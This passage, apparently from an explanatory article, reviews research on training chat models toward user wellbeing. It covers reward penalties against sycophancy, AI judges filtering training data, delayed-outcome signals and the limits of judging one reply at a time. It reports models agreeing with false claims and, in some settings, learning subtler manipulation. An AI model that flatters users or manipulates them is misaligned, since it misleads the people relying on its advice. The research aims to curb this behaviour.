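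If a developer knows which behaviour to prevent, it can correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. In the example above, a penalty of 0.5 points for agreeing with a false claim keeps the share of agreeing replies at 20%. This method doesn't need data on delayed outcomes, but it requires a program that reliably detects agreement with false claims. No such program can determine whether someone is right to leave their job. AI judges also have limits. Williams and colleagues used them to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, which helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation.

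Anderson and colleagues' proposed mode would combine expert criteria with delayed outcomes. The training signal that takes the fewest resources scores single replies on features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as whether a reply invites the user to consider the other person's view or offers comfort without endorsing a doubtful claim. A second signal, which takes more resources, comes from a value function that predicts how a conversation will eventually turn out. The third takes the most and compares whole conversations by the regret or clarity that people report later. They suggest using follow-up surveys for evaluation first, and for training only once researchers have validated them.

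This order makes sense because the value function and the comparisons both need many late answers, which are noisy. Anderson and colleagues reply to the objection about noise by pointing out that current substitutes also affect people's lives and go unchecked. That is a fair criticism of approval, but it doesn't make wellbeing easier to learn from. People who choose a wellbeing mode will also differ from those who don't, so to find out whether it works, a developer would have to give it to a random half of those who ask for it.

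Another problem with written principles, according to Denton and colleagues, is that these methods generally judge one output at a time. A judge who sees only tonight's message to the user with the ambiguous romantic signals may reasonably approve of a comforting reply, and do the same every night for a month. A therapist or an AI judge with the whole month's conversations could notice the repetition without waiting for a questionnaire. But neither would know whether the user had ever asked the other person how they felt, unless the user mentioned it.
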